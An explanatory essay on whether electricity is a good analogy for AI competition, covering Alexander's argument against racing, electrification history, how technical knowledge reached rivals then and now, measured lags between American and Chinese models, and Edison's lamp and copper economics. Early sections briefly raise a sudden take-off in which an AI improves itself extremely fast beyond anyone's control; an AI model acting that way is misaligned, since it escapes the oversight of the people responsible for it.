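# Electricity as an analogy for AI competition: inventors, commercialisers and the question of who won

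## The claim that nobody won electricity

The electricity analogy compares artificial intelligence (AI) with electric light and power, which spread through cities, factories and homes between about 1880 and 1930. Technology executives use the comparison mainly to convey how widely AI will reach. People who doubt that countries are in an "AI race" use it to argue that nobody won electricity. Several countries built electrical industries, a few businessmen made fortunes, and every rich country ended up with electricity.

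In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked who won the electricity race. He suggested that it may have been Thomas Edison, the American inventor who sold both lamps and the current to light them. But he pointed out that Edison's descendants do not rule the world, and that Menlo Park, the New Jersey village where Edison had his laboratory, never became "a second Rome".

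### Alexander's argument

Alexander was answering people who oppose any delay to AI on the ground that China, or someone else, might then win. His reply comes down to three steps:

1. Electricity made some people rich, but it left the balance of power between countries as it was, and today every developed country has it.
2. If AI is an ordinary transformative technology, about as important as electricity, cars or computers, it will go the same way.
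3. Being first with AI is therefore worth little to a country, and does not justify taking much risk.

He tells the history of cars and computers in the same way. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, and their home cities still make cars, but Toyota and Tesla now matter as much as the companies Benz and Ford founded. Computing developed through many small improvements, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing to Bill Gates, and chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan.

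Alexander thinks a technology is worth racing for when it has a threshold. Nuclear weapons had one, because a country either had them or was stuck with ordinary bombs. Stealth bombers didn't, because when the United States built them, its rivals had planes that were slightly worse and slightly easier to detect. He puts AI with the bombers, because a country two years behind still has models, though weaker ones. His one exception is a sudden take-off, in which an AI crosses some threshold and then improves itself extremely fast.

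That exception lets him accuse some of his opponents of inconsistency. They hold that AI is just another technology, so nobody needs to worry about controlling it, but also that the United States must be the first to develop it, no matter what. If AI is just another technology, a lead matters little and there is time to be careful. A lead might matter a great deal if a sudden take-off is possible, but so would the danger that nobody can control the result.

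The historical claims vary greatly in strength. Nobody disputes that electricity made some people rich. It is true that all developed countries now have it, but this is close to circular, since a country without a reliable supply would hardly count as developed. It also describes only the present. A country could have trailed for thirty years, and lost a war or a generation of growth in the meantime, and still have every house connected now. So the argument depends mostly on the claim about the balance of power. Alexander writes that electricity "didn't even especially advantage America", but offers no figures. He also allows that a lead in AI might "tip the balance of a badly timed war", which is a large concession when the rivals are the United States and China.

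The last step depends on how large the risks are. Someone who thinks hurrying adds almost no danger could accept everything Alexander writes about Edison and still want to hurry, because even a small, temporary lead would then be worth having.

### Four meanings of winning

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "win", which can mean at least four things. A person, firm or country can win by inventing first. A firm can win by earning the largest profits, and it need not be the firm that invented first. A pioneer is early to invent or demonstrate a technology, while a commercialiser turns the invention into something customers can buy and use at a profitable price. A country can win by gaining an advantage in wealth or arms. A firm or country can also win lasting dominance, a lead so large that rivals can no longer catch up, which writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage.

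Alexander's joke about emperors rules out only lasting dominance. He concedes that Edison did well out of the business. He also denies that America gained much, but that is a separate claim, which could be false even though no electrical empire ever arose. Later sections test the record of electricity and the prospects of AI against all four meanings of winning.

Some sceptics doubt only that dominance would last. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that AI may become extremely powerful. It questions whether the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep it to itself. It argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, and that the United States also lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

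### The electrical background

A dynamo is a machine that generates electric current when a steam engine or water turbine spins its coils of wire in a magnetic field. A factory or hotel could run its own dynamo in the basement. A central station is a power plant that sells electricity to many customers over wires, so they need no machinery except their lamps and motors.

Direct current flows one way, while alternating current reverses direction many times a second. This reversal allows a transformer, a device made of wire coils around an iron core, to raise or lower the voltage. The power a line carries equals voltage times current, but the power it wastes as heat grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Stations could therefore send alternating current a long way at high voltage,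 and transformers near the customers could lower it to a safe level. Early direct-current systems had no cheap way to change voltage like this, so their customers had to be within a mile or so of the station.

Practical dynamos came onto the market in the 1870s. Edison produced his incandescent lamp in 1879 and opened the Pearl Street central station in New York in 1882, and alternating-current systems followed later that decade. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the arrival of electricity in the United States to 1894, the year it gives for the start of hydroelectric power at Niagara Falls. It estimates that electricity then supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Factories adopted electricity fastest between 1899 and 1919. Regional grids and machines with their own motors became common only after 1915, and adoption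 levelled off around 1929, fifty years after Edison's lamp. Most American farms still had no connection, and in 1935 the federal government set up an agency to bring power to them.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology that changes a whole economy in this way a general-purpose technology. As Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined it in the 1990s, such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes it easier to invent and produce other new things. The last feature is also why its benefits come late. An electric motor brings its full benefit only once someone has designed machines and factories around it.

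Breadth here means the variety of uses, not the number of them. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity and AI as sources of military power, gives the screw as an example of a technology that lacks it. Screws are used throughout the economy, but only to fasten things together.

Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that most technologies have all three features to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. General-purpose technologies also differ considerably from one another. The two economists found that electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries than information technology, but that information technology improved much faster, and its price fell at least a hundred times as quickly as electricity's had. Calling two technologies general-purpose is thus weak evidence that they will follow the same timetable.

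*AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three conditions. This is easy to accept and supports the comparison, but none of the conditions concerns who gains. A technology could spread to every industry and still make one country much stronger than its neighbours, or give one firm most of the profit. Scholars have also given less attention to who gains. *Engines of Power* counted 365 articles on the academic database JSTOR that used the term "general purpose technology", of which 262 were in economics journals and 33 in political science and international relations journals combined.

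### Slogans, factories and races

The most familiar version of the comparison comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded Google's deep-learning project and later became chief scientist at the research arm of the Chinese company Baidu. "AI is the new electricity", he told a Silicon Valley conference, as Knowledge at Wharton reported. Lynch (2017) recorded a fuller version from a talk at Stanford's business school, where Ng said he had trouble thinking of an industry that AI would not transform within several years. Ng was describing how widely AI would be used, and he did not discuss rivalry between countries. He thought a shortage of data and skilled people was holding AI back, since each business would have to fit AI to its own needs.

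Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, compares producing AI output to generating electricity. In his keynote at the company's 2024 conference, which the journalist Junko Yoshida examined in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Where Nvidia's Huang Went Wrong on Thomas Edison vs. AI*, Huang called data centres that run AI models "AI factories". In his comparison, the generators of the industrial age produced electricity, which was invisible and valuable, and the new factories produce tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process and generate. Nvidia sells the equipment for such factories, so the comparison suits its business, though Huang's history may be no less accurate for that. The comparison describes how AI is supplied but leaves open whether one producer or fifty will supply it.

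The language of racing reached Washington by another route. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Addressed to the new president, it said that "America Must Win the AI War". Six months later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which bears the heading "Winning the Race" and opens by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, whichever competitor builds the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. It says that America and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race" against the Soviet Union. In a statement at the front of the document, Trump calls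 for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

The goals in *America's AI Action Plan* cover all four meanings of winning: the most powerful systems, economic rewards, military benefits and a dominance that the country will "achieve and maintain". Yet its section on adoption resembles what a historian might write about electrification. The White House writes there that "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations, is a bigger obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI than a lack of models or tools. On its web page for the plan, the White House also says that growth comes from the uses of a technology. If so, a country with the best models could gain less than one that put ordinary models to work sooner.

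Critics of the plan's language have focused on the lack of a finish line. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson concede that "race" suited the contest for the Moon, which had an obvious end. They argue that military AI is a continuing build-up of capabilities with no endpoint, and that past arms races between great powers gave the leader only a temporary advantage because weapons spread to every state with the means to build them. In their view, the only way to win such a contest for good is to disable the rival permanently, whether by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research, or by a threat of annihilation credible enough to force lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson write that if officials have that in mind, they should tell the public.

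The economist Jason Furman reached the same view from the commercial side. "I don't think there is a finish line", he told the Harvard Gazette (Sweet 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). He compared the leading AI companies to makers of a car whose top speed keeps rising, from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about the difference, but everyone else would be content with 100. By this analogy, competition for the best model may matter to fewer and fewer customers, while most people and firms get by with something well short of it.

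Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a White House adviser, as the plan's primary staff drafter, yet he shares the objection. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, he calls "race" an "especially inapt metaphor" because a race needs clear boundaries and a defined end. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, likewise objects in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* to treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also argues that victories in the nuclear arms race and the space race did not last long or mean much.

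The lack of a finish line counts against the idea of a single decisive victory, and against the comparison with the Moon landing, but it does not make a lead worthless. Shipping and banking have no finish line either, and countries have grown rich and strong by leading in them for a century. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model "just may not work". Arbel and Tokson also think that an American lead is worth having, but they object that the government treats it as different in kind from a lead in any other industry, and so skips the usual weighing of costs and benefits. They quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said of military AI that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people want from it. This is the opposite of Alexander's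 third step. Which of the two is nearer the truth depends on how much a temporary lead can be worth, and the lack of a finish line does not settle that.

### A historian's objections

Peter Norton, who teaches the history of technology at the University of Virginia, thinks people should drop the comparison. The analogy "is not absurd, but it's too flawed to be useful", he told Yoshida for her article for the Edge AI and Vision Alliance. He grants that both technologies can bring a capacity that used to be distant and concentrated to many places, that they support countless applications, and that they met with utopian hopes and panic.

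Norton's main objection is that electricity is elemental and AI is not. Electricity supplied light and then power, which he calls enablers of tools more than tools. He compares electricity to the heat and water in a kitchen, and AI to good equipment that adds precision and convenience. He also objects to Huang's idea of AI factories. For Norton, the real AI factories are the scattered, poorly paid workers who label images so that models can learn from them. He adds that AI companies take other people's creative work as raw material without paying for it.

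Most of this has little to do with competition. Computers are also tools that run on electricity, and they still reached every rich country, so an AI that is "only" equipment could spread in the same way. The complaint about labelling work concerns how companies share their earnings with workers and artists. Even if it is entirely right, it does not determine which company or country comes out ahead.

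Norton observes that AI itself depends on electric power. Yoshida cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres, which used an estimated 460 terawatt-hours in 2022, could use more than 1,000 in 2026, roughly as much as Japan consumes. A country may therefore lead in AI models but trail in the power needed to run them. The White House acknowledges that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, while China has rapidly built out its grid. Early electrical firms similarly depended on coal and copper. Such dependence gives a rival that is behind in research another way to compete.

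Norton also compares the rivalry between direct and alternating current to the one between symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and neural networks, which learn from data. Alternating current and neural networks both won after their opponents had damaged their reputations, which suggests that an early favourite can lose. The comparison is loose, because symbolic AI and neural networks were mainly rival research programmes, whereas a town that chose a type of current had to buy generators and wiring to match.

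Norton is most useful on who invented what. Two days after Huang's speech, Saurabh Dighe, a Microsoft vice president, told an audience of engineers that Benjamin Franklin discovered electricity, that this led to Edison's light bulb, and that AI had its own "light bulb moment" when ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Norton describes more steps. The Leyden jar made it possible to store a static charge. The voltaic pile, an early battery, then made it possible to draw a continuous current, and later generators could produce power in quantity. Neither Franklin nor Edison invented any of these. All of them existed by the middle of the nineteenth century, and what remained was to distribute power at a reasonable cost.

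## Many inventors, and how knowledge reached rivals

Distributing power at a reasonable cost required a better generator, a lamp people would want indoors and, for alternating current, a transformer and a motor. Inventors in at least six countries worked on these, often within months of each other, so electricity has no single inventor.

### Who built the components

Michael Faraday found in 1831 that moving a magnet near a coil of wire produces a current. The first generators used permanent magnets, which were weak. A self-exciting dynamo feeds some of its own current to electromagnets, which builds a trace of leftover magnetism into a strong field. Werner Siemens announced this principle in Berlin in January 1867. Charles Wheatstone had worked it out separately in London, and the Royal Society heard papers on both men's work at the same meeting that February. Samuel Varley, another English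 engineer, had applied for a patent on the same idea in December 1866.

Early generators overheated and gave an uneven current. Zénobe Gramme, a Belgian working in Paris, largely fixed both problems around 1871 by winding the coils on a ring. His dynamo was the first to succeed commercially, according to Brittain's *Electric Power and Light Industry*. Antonio Pacinotti had built a similar ring in Italy about ten years earlier but never turned it into a product.

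Joseph Swan, a chemist in Newcastle, showed a carbon lamp to local audiences in the winter of 1878–79. Edison's first successful lamp burned at Menlo Park the following October. Swan's early lamps used a thick carbon rod with low resistance, while Edison's used a thin filament with high resistance. The power a lamp draws equals the square of the current times the resistance, so a lamp with a hundred times the resistance needs only a tenth of the current for the same power, and much thinner copper wires can supply it. McKenzie (2018), in *AC/DC lessons*, credits Edison's success over Swan to this higher resistance and to longer-lasting bulbs. IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine, calls Edison the inventor of "a practical and economical incandescent lamp" rather than the inventor of the light bulb.

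Several inventors developed the transformer. Lucien Gaulard, a Frenchman, and John Gibbs, an Englishman, demonstrated theirs in London in 1883 and on a line of about 40 kilometres at Turin in 1884. They connected their transformers in series, one after another along the same circuit, so when one customer switched off some lamps, the voltage changed for everyone else. Ottó Bláthy, an engineer at the Ganz works in Budapest, saw the Turin installation. In 1885 he and his colleagues Károly Zipernowsky and Miksa Déri produced transformers with closed iron cores and connected each one separately across the supply, which kept the voltage steady. In America, the industrialist George Westinghouse bought rights to the Gaulard and Gibbs design and set William Stanley to improve it. By March 1886 Stanley was using his version to light shops in Great Barrington, Massachusetts.

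The race to the alternating-current motor was closer. Galileo Ferraris in Turin and Nikola Tesla in New York both realised that two alternating currents, slightly out of step, create a rotating magnetic field that can turn a rotor without electrical contact. Ferraris published in March 1888, and Tesla's American patents followed in May. Edison Tech Center's *AC Power History and Timeline* places Tesla and Oliver Shallenberger, a Westinghouse engineer, a couple of months behind Ferraris. But Tesla had filed his first applications in autumn 1887, so the order depends on whether one counts filing or publication.

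The leading countries also acquired the technology at about the same time. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, co-author of *Engines of Power*, cites Mark Zachary Taylor's finding that the United States, Germany, Britain and France built their first central stations, electric trams and alternating-current systems within nine years of one another. A first station might light only a few streets, so this is evidence of who knew how to build one, but not of how much electricity each country went on to use.

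These leads were short for two reasons. Siemens and Wheatstone reached the same idea independently, and so did Ferraris and Tesla, probably because they had read the same physics and faced the same problems. Bláthy and Stanley started from someone else's machine, so secrecy could have hindered them, but it would not have slowed Wheatstone.

### How electrical knowledge travelled

Inventors did little to keep their work secret. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the design, so any engineer could read how a rival's machine worked and look for a design that the patent's claims didn't cover. By the early 1880s, as Brittain describes, electrical journals, engineering societies, exhibitions and university courses were multiplying. Westinghouse learned of the Gaulard and Gibbs transformer from an English engineering journal.

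Exhibitions let engineers inspect the machines themselves. The Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 featured a dynamo that William Anthony, a Cornell professor, had copied from Gramme's five-year-old Paris design. Brittain thinks it was probably the first dynamo built in America. At the Paris electrical exhibition of 1881, visitors could compare Edison's lamps with those of Swan and two other makers. Edison's display impressed Emil Rathenau, a Berlin engineer, so much that he secured the German rights, and in 1883 he founded the company that became AEG.

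Edison's backers set up or licensed companies like this in several countries. An Edison station at Holborn Viaduct in London was running in early 1882, months before Pearl Street opened, and stations on the Pearl Street model soon followed in Paris, Berlin and Milan. Canadian businessmen who had seen the American systems also bought licences. The foreign companies paid for equipment and patents, but they also trained engineers who didn't work for Edison. In 1891, eight years after adopting Edison's system, AEG demonstrated a better one. With a Swiss firm, Oerlikon, it sent alternating current 175 kilometres from Lauffen to an exhibition in Frankfurt, farther than anyone had sent useful amounts of power before.

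Firms could also license technology they had not invented. Westinghouse agreed to pay Tesla $2.50 for every horsepower of alternating-current machinery sold, according to McKenzie, and later built steam turbines using the patents of the British engineer Charles Parsons. Tesla had worked for Edison in 1884 and left after Edison rejected his ideas about alternating current. Frank Sprague, another former Edison employee, started his own motor company in 1884. He electrified the streetcars of Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, and Brittain calls that system the prototype for the whole industry.

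### Edison's lamp patent

Edison's best legal chance of keeping rivals out was his lamp patent, which he applied for on 4 November 1879 and received on 27 January 1880. Its main claim covered a high-resistance carbon filament sealed in a glass bulb with the air pumped out. Other manufacturers sold such lamps anyway.

In 1885 the Edison company sued one of them, the United States Electric Lighting Company, which Westinghouse later took over. The defendant argued that several people had made carbon lamps before Edison, including Swan and the Americans William Sawyer and Albon Man. The two sides spent years collecting testimony. In July 1891 a federal judge in New York upheld the patent, finding that the earlier lamps had lacked Edison's thin, high-resistance filament and had not worked well enough to sell. An appeals court agreed in October 1892.

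An American patent then lasted seventeen years, which would have protected the lamp until January 1897. But the law ended a patent early if a foreign patent on the same invention expired first, and Edison's Canadian patent expired in November 1894. After waiting more than twelve years for a final ruling, the company had about 25 months left to enforce the patent.

Even then, the company could not fully enforce Edison's lamp patent. Some manufacturers argued that Heinrich Göbel, a German immigrant in New York, had made the same lamp in the 1850s. Most judges rejected the story, but one in St Louis found it plausible enough to refuse an order against a local manufacturer. Westinghouse lit the Chicago world's fair of 1893 with a two-piece lamp that his engineers had designed to avoid Edison's claims.

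In Britain the patent worked much better. Edison's and Swan's companies merged there in 1883, and to defend Edison's British patent the joint company had to argue in court that Swan, one of its founders, had not made a true filament lamp before Edison. The courts upheld the patent from 1886, which gave the company control of filament lamps until the patent expired in 1893. The British case weakens the American evidence that patents could not protect a lead. With faster American courts, Edison might have had the lamp market there to himself for most of the 1880s, although he would still have lost it eventually.

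### The same channels in AI

AI researchers publish their work, much as electrical engineers did. In 2017 a group at Google published a freely available paper describing the transformer, a neural-network design that weighs how much each word in a passage bears on the others. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the design to overtake Google. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019, but rivals were already building on it by then.

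Developers can also give away the finished product by releasing a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone can then run and alter this open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers use it over the internet. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analyses 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models, of which 189 were official releases and 1,792 were versions that outsiders had adapted from existing models. Licensing an electrical design was a more expensive way to spread it, because the licensee still had to build the dynamos.

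Open weights partly undo American limits on chip sales. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that Chinese companies cannot easily buy the newest chips for training, but can download and build on models that American laboratories trained on those chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, based some of its smaller models on Meta's Llama, and Meta in turn reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made its models. By the measures in *The ATOM Report* (2026), the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in December 2024 and still led in January 2026.

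Rivals can learn from a stronger closed model through distillation, in which they train their own model on its answers. They only need to ask it a great many questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. Arbel and Tokson give Anthropic's figures as more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges does not show how much their models improved. Arbel and Tokson also report that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT. That is weaker evidence, because the public web contains a lot of ChatGPT's output and a model trained on it could learn to do the same.

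Knowledge also reaches rivals when staff leave. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, much as Sprague had left Edison to start his own firm. Arbel and Tokson identify espionage as another route, and consider AI models easier to steal than nuclear secrets because the models are stored in networked data centres that private companies own.

Sometimes a rival only needs to see that something is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, meaning a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had made o1, but the model confirmed researchers' long-held suspicion that using more computing while answering would help. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

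Arbel and Tokson treat this as their most significant example, and it is a good one, though R1 had not quite caught up. On an index of model capabilities that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, R1 scored about 139. That compares with about 137 for o1-mini, released alongside the September preview, and about 143 for the full o1, released in December. It is also hard to know how far DeepSeek had got before September. If it was already working on reasoning models, R1 was partly a case of simultaneous invention, like the motors of Ferraris and Tesla.

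### How far behind the followers are

In the most recent measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

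On this measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the leading American model and three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. If a Chinese company has a stronger closed model, the gap between the two countries is smaller. The figure also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. On a different index, it scored 55 points in October, second to Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

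The average gap tends to be larger over longer periods. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models followed seven months later on average, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones for the first five months of 2026. Their organisation, Epoch AI, had found a three-month gap in October 2025.

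These figures are less exact than they look. The four-month lag corresponded to eight points on Epoch's index, about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. At the frontier's average pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, part of the problem is that models arrive in jumps. The estimated lag depends on whether one compares a follower with the leading model just above its score, the one just below, or a smooth trend line. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart, but a difference that small could still represent months of work.

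Followers also do worse on tests they cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind when the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind when they were private. The gap was wider still in hacking tests that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Raschka's general measure put the same model only 95 days behind at launch. Furman thought the second-best model might be of no use in some fields, including cybersecurity, so this gap may matter more than the average one.

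The gap may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that China could lag by up to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That would still be well within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, and far less than the nine years that separated the first electrical systems. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against dozens of strong Chinese developers, so if one Chinese developer fails, another may take its place.

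### Lithography and stealth

Some technologies have reached rivals much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson name extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft as the strongest counterexamples to their own argument, because leads in both have lasted for decades.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the machines. Each machine makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, and focuses it with mirrors that very few companies can polish accurately enough. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, some of whom had worked at ASML, had built a prototype that could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. Here too, people had changed employers, but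 hiring them did not provide ASML's suppliers or its years of practice.

Stealth aircraft are a cleaner test of whether publication is enough for rivals to catch up. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, published the theory that helped American engineers calculate how an aircraft's edges scatter radar, and the US Air Force had his work translated in 1971. The first American stealth aircraft entered service in 1983. China's first stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than fifty years after the theory was published. Stealth also shows that a lead can last a long time without being decisive, which is roughly why Alexander thought a lead was a poor reason to race.

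Arbel and Tokson attribute the difference to the source of the advantage. In lithography and stealth, the advantage comes from factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody has fully written down, whereas AI spreads through papers, paid access to models and the hiring of researchers. They add that the American lead before o1 rested largely on chips, data and money, and that o1 shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could do original work.

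Estimates of training effort partly support them. In Epoch AI's list, Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later, scored only two or three points lower, and took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many. Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative, but the difference is too large for a modest error to explain. However, Kimi K2 Thinking was matching what others had already done, and every model that set the frontier in this period came from an American company, generally with far more computing power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* therefore goes too far in concluding that frontier capability does not require large training runs at all.

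Running a popular model also takes a lot of computing power. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it lacked the capacity to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Releasing the weights was a way round this, since other organisations could then run the model on their own machines.

AI models are therefore much more like the electric lamp than like a stealth aircraft, because a capable rival can learn how to make them within months. The chips they run on are closer to the stealth aircraft, since the most advanced ones depend on lithography machines that China cannot buy. An American lead that lasted for decades would more likely come from chips than from models. However, most of the ways knowledge reaches followers depend on the leader publishing or selling something. If a company kept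 its best models for internal use, rivals could not distil them and would have less to imitate, though its staff could still leave and spies could still get in.

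## How Edison made electric light a business

Rivals could learn to make a lamp within months, but a household had no use for one unless somebody also supplied current at a price it would pay. When Edison began working on electric light in September 1878, it was already a business outdoors. Arc lamps, which give light from a continuous spark between two carbon rods, lit some streets, lighthouses and large halls. An arc lamp gave perhaps 4,000 candlepower, according to Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, against ten or twenty for a gas flame, so it was far too bright for a parlour. Edison went after domestic lighting, which made up 90 percent of the market, by IEEE-USA InSight's estimate, and was very profitable for the gas companies.

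### Pricing light against gas

Edison modelled his system on gas lighting. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Conceiving the system* describes the plan for lower Manhattan he gave the New York Sun that September. Current would travel through underground mains, as gas did. Inside each building, wires would run through the old gas pipes to lamps in converted gas fixtures, and customers would pay by meter.

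In 1880 Edison's staff surveyed the area around Wall Street that he meant to serve first. They reported about 18,000 gas jets, 90 elevators and 80 sewing machines, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a Rutgers University project that edits his records. They also noted how many jets were burning at each hour until two or three in the morning, so Edison knew when people wanted light as well as how much they bought.

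The price of gas limited what Edison could charge for electric light. Francis Upton, a Princeton-trained physicist on his staff, compared gas and electric light in an estimate that the Thomas A. Edison Papers date to about 25 September 1880. He assumed that each electric lamp would last 600 hours and replace a gas jet burning five cubic feet an hour. In that time the jet would burn 3,000 cubic feet of gas, which would bring in $4.50 at $1.50 per thousand. The electric lamp would cost the company $1.50 for power and 35 cents for the lamp itself. If the company charged the same as for gas, it would have $2.65 left per lamp, or $26,500 on 10,000 lamps. On these figures, electric light could match the price of gas and still cover these costs until gas fell below about 62 cents per thousand cubic feet.

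Upton was too hopeful about the lamp, which at first cost more than a dollar to make. He also did not list interest on the buildings and mains separately, though it turned out to be the largest expense in the business. The Edison Electric Light Co was still optimistic in January 1882, when it estimated that a station for 33,000 small lamps would cost $434,500. It expected yearly receipts of $445,500 and running expenses of $97,300, so the station would have paid for itself in about fifteen months.

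### The copper calculation

All of these plans were held back by the amount of copper they needed. Gas customers could light each jet separately, and Edison wanted electric lamps to work the same way. He therefore connected his lamps in parallel, so that each one bridged the same two wires and received the full voltage. Each lamp drew its own current from the mains, so the mains had to be thick enough to carry the total.

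If the lamps need power P and the mains deliver it at voltage V, the current is P/V. Wires with resistance R lose the square of the current times R as heat, which is P²R/V², or PR/V² as a share of the power delivered. A company willing to lose a tenth of the power it delivers can therefore accept wires with a resistance of 0.1 × V²/P. Doubling the voltage quadruples the resistance it can accept, and a wire of the same length with four times the resistance contains a quarter of the copper. For a fixed percentage loss, the copper needed falls as 1/V².

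Supplying 1,000 lamps of 100 watts each, 200 metres from the station, would take 10,000 amperes at 10 volts. With a permitted loss of 10 percent, the wires could have a resistance of at most 0.0001 ohm. Each of the two conductors would have to be a copper bar about 26 centimetres square, and together they would weigh some 240 tonnes. At 100 volts, the current would be 1,000 amperes and the permitted resistance 0.01 ohm, so the conductors would weigh 2.4 tonnes.

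A lamp's resistance had to suit the voltage. Resistance equals V²/P, so a 100-watt lamp needs 1 ohm at 10 volts and 100 ohms at 100 volts. Edison's higher voltage therefore required the high-resistance filament that set his lamp apart from Swan's. He could not keep raising the voltage, because at 1,000 volts the same lamp would have needed 10,000 ohms, far more than any filament he could make, and the wiring would have been dangerous in a home. His Pearl Street station ran at 110 volts.

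Edison did not begin with this calculation. His first lamps had platinum burners, with regulators that briefly cut off the current before the metal could melt, and after a few days' work he announced that he had solved the problem. Paul Israel, who directs the Edison Papers, says the regulators were one reason Edison used parallel circuits, because a lamp that kept switching itself off would have interrupted any others in series with it. Edison noted in November 1877 that high-resistance lamps suited parallel circuits, but the editors of the Edison Papers cannot tell when he saw how much copper they would save. His assistant Charles Batchelor understood this a year later, when he wrote that a competitor's low-resistance lamp "would want enormous large conductors".

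Edison's team had calculated the resistance the filament needed but still had to find a suitable material. Platinum was expensive, and the long, thin spirals that gave it enough resistance kept breaking. Carbon had a higher resistance but burned up in air, and it became practical only after Edison's glassblower had built a much better vacuum pump. On the night of 21 October 1879 the staff watched a carbonised cotton thread of about 100 ohms glow for fourteen and a half hours. In a *Technical Note* of 22 October 1879, Upton worked out the voltage such a lamp would need and compared the cost of the system with that of gas.

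Even at 100 volts, copper was a heavy expense. In *Technical Note, July 1880*, Upton asked whether to allow 10 or 20 pounds of it per lamp. In the obvious layout, called a tree, mains branched outwards from the station with lamps all along them. The voltage fell along the way, so distant lamps burned dimmer unless the copper was very thick. Edison solved this by running separate cables, called feeders, from the station to points spread around the network. No lamps were connected to the feeders, so a voltage drop in them did not make one lamp dimmer than another, and only the short local mains had to be thick for their length. In his patent on the arrangement, *US264642A*, Edison suggested keeping the drop in the mains to about 5 percent. The loss in the feeders could be larger, depending on the local prices of copper and power.

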